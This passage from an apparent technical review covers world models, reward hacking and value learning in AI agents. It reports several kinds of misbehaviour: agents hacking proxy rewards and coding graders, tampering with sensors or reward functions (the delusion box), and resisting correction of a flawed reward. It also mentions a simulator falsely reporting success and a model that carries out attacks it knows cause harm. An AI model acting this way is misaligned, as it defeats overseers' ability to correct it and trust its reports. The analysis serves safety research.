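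The experimenter then repeats the test with rain guaranteed, and with somebody drying the road in the remaining cases. If the guess now changes at q = 5/9, the road is wet 90% of the time when it rains. Forcing rain therefore lowers the chance of a dry road from 70% to 10%, so rain must affect whether the road is wet.

Richens and Everitt extend this method to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the agent's score, including variables the agent never observes. The recovery is exact in almost all cases when the agent is optimal. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the method may miss weak causal links.

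The theorem has several demanding assumptions:

- The agent must adapt to interventions on every relevant variable in the environment.
- The variables must include all common causes.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing.
- The agent's decision must not affect anything else in the environment that influences its score.

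The last assumption is the most restrictive. It allows decisions such as guessing whether a road is wet or sorting patients by risk, which don't change the road or the risk. It excludes decisions meant to change something, such as giving a patient a drug or moving an object with a robot, so the theorem in its original form does not cover the decisions for which an agent most needs to know the effects of its actions.

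In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents must learn a causal model even when their decisions affect the environment. The proof in their earlier workshop paper required knowing a decision's direct effects in advance, and recovered only the conditions around the decision. In one of that paper's examples, an agent runs a sprinkler, scoring points for wet grass and losing points for using water. The method must be given how the sprinkler and rain wet the grass, and can then recover how likely rain is in each month.

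An agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in a fixed one. Suppose an agent's state records whether it is raining and whether the road is wet. To plan in a fixed environment, the agent needs the probability of each combination at the next step, but it doesn't need to know whether rain wets the road or a wet road brings rain. If somebody starts hosing the road, the agent does need to know this to predict whether rain will become more likely.

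Because causes can't always be learned from passive records, the theorem also implies that some training data cannot produce a robust agent. The hospital's records are an example, since they fit more than one account of the drug.

### Looking inside game-playing networks

Researchers can also look for a model directly by examining a network's internal activity. The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from random legal games in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The transformer never saw a board or the rules, but only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

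The researchers then trained *probes*, small networks that take the transformer's internal activity as input and predict what is on each square. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. Probes trained on a transformer with random weights were wrong about 26% of the time, so the best probes' accuracy depended partly on what the transformer had learned in training. Neel Nanda later found that a much simpler linear probe was enough if it labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

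A probe can find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the internal activity so that a disc appeared to have a different colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged about 0.1 errors, compared with 2.7 when the activity was left alone. The method worked even for positions that could not arise in a legal game. Richens and Everitt take this as a sign that the network uses something much like a causal model.

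This is stronger evidence of use than the theorems provide, but it concerns the observational component. A network can represent the current state of the board without being able to predict how a game would go. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a model-free agent looks ahead when it plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Using probes, they could read from the agent's network the directions in which it would later push boxes, and changing that internal plan changed what the agent did.

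### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A network can do its task almost perfectly and still have an incoherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, they nearly always proposed legal turns and arrived. A probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

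Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. A network trained on the shortest routes passed this test in only about a tenth of cases. The street map the researchers reconstructed from its output contained roads that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

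The defects mattered when the network had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A network trained on random journeys coped with detours much better. This fits Nayebi's principle, because someone who always follows the shortest route seldom needs to know what lies off it, while random journeys cover more of the map.

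In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have done well at this task. The formula that best described those predictions did not resemble Newton's, and training on a different sample of solar systems produced a different wrong formula.

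The result counts against the idea that accurate prediction always leads to the underlying law, but it doesn't show that the network lacked a world model in this section's sense. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing about gravitational force, and a network can do the same. Such a network lacks knowledge that carries over to questions outside its training, such as what would happen if a planet's mass doubled.

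Neither study contradicts the theorems. The taxi networks performed one kind of task and failed when it changed slightly, so they were not general agents. The orbit network did not choose actions.

### Current language models

Language models are closer to the general agents that the theorems describe, since they accept a wide variety of goals. But they work in environments with hidden states, changing rules and irreversible actions, all of which the main theorem excludes. Their competence is also uneven, so by Lu and colleagues' argument, they may have accurate world models in some areas and not in others.

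In their study of gravity, Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) some of the forces in a solar system and asked for the rest. The models' answers did not follow Newton's law either, although all three could have stated it. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models can do now. It does show that a model that can state a law may still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

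More recently, in the tests of simulated software environments described earlier, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, did almost as well as a model trained specially for the job. A general language model can therefore make the predictions these tests require when asked. The tests don't show whether it uses the same knowledge to choose its own actions, and the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its attacks is a reason to doubt that it does.

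## The value component: how good a predicted outcome is

An agent can't use even accurate predictions to choose between actions until it scores the predicted outcomes. For example, Claude Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out.

### Goal, reward and value

People often run together three things when they talk about what an agent values:

- The *designer's goal* is what the people who build or use the agent want. For the drug program, it is the patients' welfare.
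- The *reward model* is a function, written by hand or learned, that scores a single step. The drug program's gives 100 points for a recovery and subtracts 10 for the drug.
- The *value function* estimates the total reward still to come. It depends on the reward model, on how the environment behaves and on what the agent will do later.

Each can be wrong while the others are right. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a boat-racing game in which an agent spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The reward did not match the designers' goal, though the agent may have estimated its future score accurately. A chess program can have the opposite problem. Its reward, one point for a win, is what its designers want, but it may misjudge who is winning.

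### The Bellman equation

The value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

This is the *Bellman equation*, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The agent only has to look one step ahead, because V(s′) already includes everything after that.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it spends on its charging dock, and γ is 0.9. The doorway is one step from the dock and the corner is two.

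| State | Best action | Bellman equation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Stay | V = 1 + 0.9V | 10 |
| Doorway | Go to the dock | V = 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Corner | Go to the doorway | V = 0 + 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |

The doorway earns no reward, but it is worth 9 points because it leads to the dock. A learning system starts with guesses and repeatedly replaces each one with the right-hand side of its equation. If every guess starts at zero, the dock's value rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and eventually approaches 10. The doorway's value starts rising one update after the dock's, and the corner's starts two updates after.

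Wrong estimates spread in the same way. Suppose the doorway also leads to a cupboard that is worth nothing, but no recording shows what happens inside it, and the network estimates its value at 20. The next update raises the doorway's value to 18, and the one after that raises the corner's to 16.2. Even a robot already on the dock would now leave it for the cupboard. A robot that can practise will go in, find nothing and correct the estimate, but one that learns only from recordings has no data to correct it with. An estimate that was too low would do less damage here, because the equation uses only the highest value.

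### What comes after the fifteenth step

Suppose an agent practises on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, which are short enough to limit the build-up of prediction errors. It scores each rollout as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₄ + γ¹⁵V(s₁₅).

The last term estimates the reward that comes after the rollout ends. Without it, a delivery robot might plan to run its battery flat on step 15, since nothing later would count. If the reward is the same at every step and γ is 0.99, the last term makes up 86% of the total. An estimate of V(s₁₅) that is 10% too high then makes the total 8.6% too high, even if the model predicts all 15 steps perfectly.

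Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes so many actions that hardly any short rollout includes one. Dreamer 4 therefore needs an estimate of the rewards that lie beyond the imagined steps. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, a value head supplies this estimate, so the policy can pursue those rewards.

### Reward models on unfamiliar states

A learned reward model is most reliable on cases like its training examples, but training an agent to maximise the model's score can lead the agent to very different cases. In one experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, a robot meant to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model mistakenly gave it a high score.

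Training can cause the same kind of error in a world model. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes how researchers used reinforcement learning to further train video models for robot tasks. The reward came from one of two general-purpose scoring models, VideoAlign or UnifiedReward-Flex. They found generated videos that scored highly even though the robot failed its task.

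Averaging several scores can rank a failed outcome above a successful one. Suppose a video scores 0 for completing the task, 0.9 for physical realism and 0.9 for picture quality. Its average is 0.6, which beats a video that scores 1, 0.4 and 0.3. The paper's remedy is a gate that stops good scores on the other measures from making up for a failed task. This helps only if the system can recognise failure. The Qwen team's simulator raised its ratings by falsely reporting that operations had succeeded, and reports like these could also get past a gate.

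A rising score may be a good sign only at first. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. In 2022, Pan and colleagues found that optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### When a proxy ranks policies differently

Skalse and colleagues gave *reward hacking* a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under the true reward function, and J₂(π) its total under a proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable* if the agent has two available policies, π and π′, such that

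J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π would look like an improvement but make things worse. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*.

The example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers are the rewards for cleaning each room, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The missing room never outweighs a room that the proxy counts |
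| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen, which is worth more |

The safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can vary how often it does things. For example, the proxy in the first row gives a score of 1 to a robot that cleans only the attic, every day, and 0.9 to a robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. But the second robot does more good, by 1.9 to 1.

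Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which changing these counts improves the total fastest. If the directions for the two functions differ, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because the agent can still make small changes in every direction.

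The result is more encouraging if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies. The 2022 paper states that an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward then always exists, if at least two policies have different counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which mainly extends the definition from wrong rewards to wrong dynamics, shows that this condition is too weak. If there are only two policies, one better than the other, a proxy can only give the true ranking, reverse it, or prefer neither policy, which makes it constant.

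The same problem arises with a longer list of policies if all their counts lie on one straight line, for example if the policies differ only in how often the robot cleans the kitchen instead of the attic. The original proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops when two policies first tie. When the counts lie on a line, all the policies tie at once, so the resulting proxy is constant. The corrected theorem excludes this case, and the paper calls the oversight minor.

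### How much the theorem should worry a designer

A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. The definition counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to find it, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably too strict. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward function would undervalue doing so.

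*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes a definition based on results. It starts from a reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before optimisation, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the test as

J(π*) < J(π_ref),

where π* is the best policy according to the proxy, π_ref is the reference policy, and J measures true reward. If the cleaning robot used to clean two rooms a day and optimisation leaves it cleaning only the attic, that is reward hacking. If it used to clean half a room a day on average, the same result is an improvement.

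Laidlaw's definition is closer to what a designer wants to know, but applying it requires an estimate of the true reward after optimisation. The 2022 definition concerns what could go wrong on any path training might take, and the theorem shows that almost no proxy can rule that out. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

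An agent may also need some knowledge of its grader to exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examined language models on coding tasks where an automatic grader could accept solutions that did not do the intended task. It measured whether a model could judge its own solution, predict what the grader would accept, and identify a way to exploit the difference. In more than one model family, visible hacking appeared only in models that showed measurable signs of these abilities, and both appeared only above a certain model size.

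Larger models are better at many things, so the pattern doesn't prove that modelling the grader causes hacking. Tuning models to follow instructions seemed to make them better at modelling the grader, but safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking, so a model that doesn't hack may still be able to.

### Values that follow the wrong feature

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward function that is correct throughout training, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a case in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could follow a red expert that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the red figure. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite the penalties.

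An agent can learn the wrong goal when two goals call for the same behaviour in almost all training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk with two proportions: α, the share of training situations that distinguish the goals, and β, the share of situations after deployment that do. If α is 1% and β is 95%, an agent with the wrong goal behaves correctly in at least 99% of training situations but may go wrong in 95% of situations after deployment.

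Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested which features agents come to value. They trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. An agent received 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The 12 possible objects combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents learned to find one object each, and another 96 learned a second object after the first.

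The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including objects with a colour or shape the agents had never seen, for 100 episodes each. By giving each object a single score for each agent, they could predict which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. The choices would not have followed such a pattern if unfamiliar objects had simply confused the agents.

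Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, so an agent trained on red crosses would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring. Nothing in the reward favoured shape. Earlier research had found the same bias in convolutional networks, which these agents used, so other kinds of agent may favour other features.

Agents also continued to value features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. An agent trained on black crosses and then on red crosses would therefore place little value on red. This may matter for language models, which are also trained in stages, but Brown and Young deliberately studied a toy setting and did not test language models.

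### When the model's concepts change

Even a correct goal can lose its meaning when the agent improves its world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. Its example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the agent can no longer use the old definition to judge which states are good.

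De Blanc's proposal is to translate each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. If φ(s | s′) is the probability that new state s′ corresponds to old state s, the new utility (the score the goal gives to a state) is

U′(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) U(s).

A program chooses the translation φ and a second translation in the other direction so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

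He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four cells until it discovers a fifth. The program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second cell with the old second cell, and the fourth cell with the old third. It split the middle cell about equally between the old second and third cells. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

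The method is less convincing for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would give the new third cell a utility of about 0.5 and the new fourth cell a utility of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if the designer meant "next to the right-hand end" but wrong if the designer meant "two steps from the left". Both goals picked out the same cell in the old model, so the translation cannot recover which one the designer meant. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

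Systems with learned latent states can have the same problem whenever they retrain, because the reward head learns to predict reward from the encoder's codes, and an update to the encoder may change what the numbers in those codes mean. Dreamer 4 keeps training the reward head and dynamics while the policy trains, so that both keep working.

### The delusion box

If an agent's reward depends on what it observes, it can increase the reward by changing its observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses this problem with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. The agent's model may correctly predict what the box will do, so this failure differs from one in which a model wrongly treats its own choice as evidence.

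Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent gives probability P to the box's existence, and it expects an average reward of r̄ without using the box. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent could get the maximum reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If it expects half the maximum reward from honest work, it will use the box once P passes two thirds.

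Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking a particular observation would also use the box. They argue the same of an agent that tries to predict its observations correctly, because it could use the box to make them all the same. Representation collapse is a similar shortcut, in which the network changes its encoder instead of its sensors. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it created itself. The argument concerns the incentives of idealised agents with unlimited computing power, so it does not predict what a particular trained system will do.

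### Valuing states instead of observations

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first infer a model of the environment from its history, then calculate utility from the states in that model. When the agent is unsure about the state, it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) u(h, z),

where h is the history of observations and actions and z is a possible history of hidden states.

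A robot whose job is to bring a diamond to a goal area illustrates the difference. Its camera covers four squares, and it can stick pictures of diamonds to the lens. If its reward depends on the camera image, it gets more reward from four pictures than from one real diamond. The pictures earn it no reward if the reward depends on its beliefs. The robot's history includes sticking them on, so its model predicts that it will see diamonds whether or not any are there. Seeing them is therefore no longer evidence, and the robot still believes that the goal area is empty.

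Hibbard's example shows that such an agent can have a reason to keep its sensors working. The environment has three hidden switches that change in a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of an irregular change at each step. The agent sees two of the switches and scores a point when its action matches the third. With its sensors intact, it can work out the third switch from what it saw one step earlier. If it overrode its sensors, its uncertainty would grow with each step until it could only guess, so it leaves them alone.

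Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a fully predictable environment, because an agent that has learned the pattern no longer needs to look. The proposal also needs a way to find the right object in a model that the agent has not yet learned. A designer might specify "John Smith's health", but the learned model might contain nothing that matches. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer, an error far simpler than tampering and just as harmful.

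### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent that values states could still rewrite the function that scores them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate problem from tampering with sensors. One solution they analyse, which Schmidhuber proposed earlier, is to judge every plan by the reward function that the agent has now. At time k, the agent replaces

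Σ R(sₜ; θₜ) with Σ R(sₜ; θₖ),

where θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at time t. A plan to change the settings so that everything earns the maximum then gains nothing, because the present settings score the results.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The agent can pass the user, who will correct the function, or step on squares that change its settings directly.

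| How the agent judges plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, then collects both |
| By the present function, taking into account how later changes would affect its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the present function, as if its later actions would follow that function too | Leaves the settings alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
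| By its best estimate of what the user wants | Goes to the user to find out, then collects diamonds |

The second agent does not tamper with its settings, but it resists having a mistake in them corrected. It expects that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, which its present function counts as a loss. The third agent has no reason to resist correction, but it has no reason to protect its settings from accidents either. The fourth can prepare for new information about the user's wishes, but it depends on correct assumptions about how the user's behaviour reveals those wishes. In some circumstances it might have a reason to interrogate the user by force.

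These results depend on assumptions about what the reward function can affect. For example, if other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change that function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

### What valuing states leaves unsolved

Under the stated assumptions, combining the two proposals removes the agent's incentive to tamper with either its sensors or its reward function. The agent could still fail at its task for other reasons.

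The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. An agent that foresees this may try to stop engineers from updating its world model, even when the update would make the model more accurate. The agent may also find beliefs that the reward function misinterprets, which would be reward hacking inside the agent.

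The observations must at least sometimes reveal whether the task is complete, because a belief state cannot contain information that the history lacks. A goal that was wrong to begin with also stays wrong, as with the boat that spun in circles without tampering with its sensors or its reward function.

The proposals also assume that the agent chooses actions by scoring their predicted results. Many agents instead learn a policy from rewards computed from sensor readings or test results. If tampering raises those rewards during training, the training will reinforce it, even if a planner with the same knowledge would have avoided it. Everitt and colleagues left the development of practical algorithms from their designs, and tests in trained agents, to later work.

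### Does value belong in a world model?

The main argument for keeping value separate is that the same knowledge can serve many goals. In Zhu's notation, the transition distribution depends on the environment, e, and the reward depends on the task, g. A robot can use one model of a kitchen for both cooking and cleaning. Someone who wants the kitchen clean could even share that model with someone who wants it dirty, and no observation would show either goal to be false. A value function is harder to reuse because it can become wrong when the task, the environment or the agent's later behaviour changes.

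De Blanc's corridor and Hibbard's John Smith examples both show that a goal defined over modelled states depends on the model's concepts, so engineers cannot safely replace either the goal or the model without checking the other. The task also helps determine which details are worth modelling, and some systems learn only what they need to estimate values accurately. The world model and the value component often share a network, as in Dreamer 4, whose reward head is part of the world-model transformer.

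Separating the reward signal from the goal resolves much of the disagreement. The signal is an event in the world, such as a payment or a test result, and a good world model should predict it. More accurate predictions will not settle whether the signal is worth pursuing. A coding agent that can tell which wrong answers a faulty grader will accept has an accurate model of the grader, and it could use that knowledge to report the fault or to cheat.

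## Which prediction errors spoil decisions

Once an agent can score outcomes, many prediction errors no longer matter because they don't change which action scores best, but others matter a great deal even when they are small. For example, Hansen and Wang's model predicted images much better after training on random actions, but its task score fell.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that dynamics models that predicted the next step better did not always lead to better control. A model can be good enough for a task without being accurate everywhere, and one that is accurate overall can still be wrong in the few situations the task depends on.

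### A model that ignores most of the world

Suppose a delivery robot starts each job in a lobby. Its two state features are whether the lift works and which of 100 slides a wall screen is showing. The slides follow a fixed order, and the lift is broken on 20% of jobs. Taking the lift earns 10 points if it works and loses 20 if it doesn't, because the robot gets stuck. Taking the ramp always earns 6.

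Model A correctly predicts whether the lift will work but always predicts slide 1. Model B predicts every slide correctly but always predicts that the lift will work.

| | Right about the lift | Right about the slide | Average accuracy | Points per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 1% | 50.5% | 9.2 |
| Model B | 80% | 100% | 90% | 4 |

Model B predicts correctly far more often, but a robot that plans with it would do worse than one that always takes the ramp. If a network has room to learn only one of the two features, training for accuracy favours Model B, because learning about the slides corrects many more errors than learning about the lift.

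Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when such a simplified model is as good as the real thing. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, a model produces the update

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where π chooses the action a, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the policy's own action in place of the best one. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

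Model A is value equivalent to the real lobby for every policy and every function that ignores the slide. Because the reward also ignores the slide, a planner that starts from such a function never needs one that depends on the slide. It therefore finds the same plan as it would with a perfect model. A full table of transition probabilities for one action has 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries, while a table for the lift alone has only four.

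Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions to the sets can only reduce the number of equivalent models. Only the true model is left when the sets include all policies and all functions. They also prove that training a model to maximize likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. In their experiments on small control problems, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when the models had limited capacity.

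### What MuZero learned

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), is the best-known system of this kind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched through future moves using the rules of the game. MuZero searched with a learned model instead and still played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

MuZero encodes the board or screen into a hidden state. Its model takes that state and a move and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. It also predicts the value and the best moves. Training compares only the predicted rewards, values and moves with their targets. The hidden state therefore doesn't have to describe the board, and the system can learn whatever internal rules make its plans accurate.

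Good play does not show that the model is value equivalent to the game. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the game Breakout, then compared the model's estimates with the rewards that action sequences actually earned. The estimates were accurate over a step or two, but the errors grew steadily over five to ten steps, even for the agent's own policy. The errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also badly misjudged the better policies the same agent learned later.

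This limits how much planning can improve the agent, since a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't rate it as better. He et al. removed the network that suggests promising moves, and the search failed completely in two of the three environments. The unguided search worked much better when they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. The suggestions had kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

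### Moving errors without changing their total

An experimenter has to hold the amount of error fixed to measure how much its location matters. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) does this in a simulated 8-by-8 grid where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six describe things that matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and the other six describe distractions, such as a colour and a wandering object.

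Wang and colleagues built 48 models by taking the true rules and adding different amounts of random noise to the relevant and irrelevant numbers. All used the same planner. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one whose noise fell mainly on irrelevant numbers reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as a perfect model, while the one with more noise on the relevant numbers reached it 37% of the time.

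They propose measuring *decision-relevant prediction error*,

(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²,

averaged over many rollouts of H steps. Here ŝₜⱼ is the prediction for number j at step t, sₜⱼ is its true value, and the weight wⱼ is zero for anything irrelevant. Giving every number the same weight yields the ordinary total error. Across the 48 models and seven that learned from data, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, and decision-relevant error had one of −0.84. (At −1, a higher error would always mean a lower success rate.)

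The strong correlation is partly built in, because the planner uses only the six relevant numbers. Among the seven learned models, neither kind of error reliably predicted which would succeed more often. One model trained without a penalty for errors on the irrelevant numbers had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted from its training data. A model may therefore need to predict a feature in practice even if it could safely ignore that feature in theory.

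Another model learned from random movements, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but when the agent picked up the key, the model predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key". The true value was 1, and the door opened only at 0.5 or above. Every imagined route to the goal therefore ended at a locked door, and the agent never succeeded. An average over all steps hides an error like this because the event is rare.

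Relevance also depends on the task. In a second version of the grid, the colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour to one with noise on a distraction instead. Both had succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new one, the model with the noisy colour fell to 82% and the other stayed at 97%, although the model with the noisy colour had slightly less total error.

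A designer who doesn't know which numbers are relevant has to estimate their weights, which is harder. Wang and colleagues tried this by learning a value function and testing how much its output changed when they altered each number. This put 39–42% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Even a nearly correct list can mislead, since adding just the colour to the six relevant numbers weakened the correlation between error and success among the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

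### Errors that change the ranking

An error in a relevant prediction is still harmless if it affects every option equally. Suppose three routes really take 10, 12 and 15 minutes. If a model predicts 15, 17 and 20, it is wrong by 5 minutes each time, but an agent using it still picks the fastest route. If the model instead predicts 11.5, 10.5 and 15, its errors are at most 1.5 minutes, but the agent picks the slower second route.

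Shared errors are common in practice. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) splits a model's error into a part shared by all the candidate actions and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, measure the error that remains after removing harmless errors. They shift and rescale a model's predicted costs to fit the true costs as closely as possible, which cannot change the order of the options. If the largest remaining error is D, the true cost of the chosen option is at most 2D above that of the best option. In the worst case, the adjusted prediction is D too low for the chosen option and D too high for the best one.

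They tested this in simulation by fixing a planner's list of 128 candidate plans and running every plan in the simulator. Further training cut squared prediction error by 23% for each of two models, one for pushing a T-shaped block and one for moving a cube. It closed 57% of the gap between the plans chosen using the model's predictions and those that would have been chosen using the actual outcomes for the block, but only 8% for the cube, which could be chance. The remaining error fell by 19% for the block and 3% for the cube. Across 18 such comparisons, the improvement in choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the fall in the remaining error and 0.61 with the fall in squared error.

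Ordinary accuracy is therefore still a partial guide to planning success during normal training, more so than Wang and colleagues' results with deliberately rearranged errors suggest. It may be most useful early on. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) followed a model of the block task through five more passes over its training data. The first pass cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94%. Over the later passes, the error kept falling but was almost uncorrelated with planning success (−0.01).

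Their results also show that random variation in evaluation can easily be mistaken for progress. One unchanged model's success rate on a cube task ranged from 58% to 84%, depending only on the random seed used for evaluation.

### When to trust a model's choice

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) describe a model that generated a sharp video of a simulated robot arm reaching its target. When the arm carried out the action in that video, it missed. Another model generated a video in which the arm was blurred, but it led the planner to choose the best available action.

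Kim and colleagues measure decisions by their *regret*, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. Their analysis starts from a bound:

regret ≤ ε × ‖α* − α_π‖ + (predicted value of the best action − predicted value of the planner's action).

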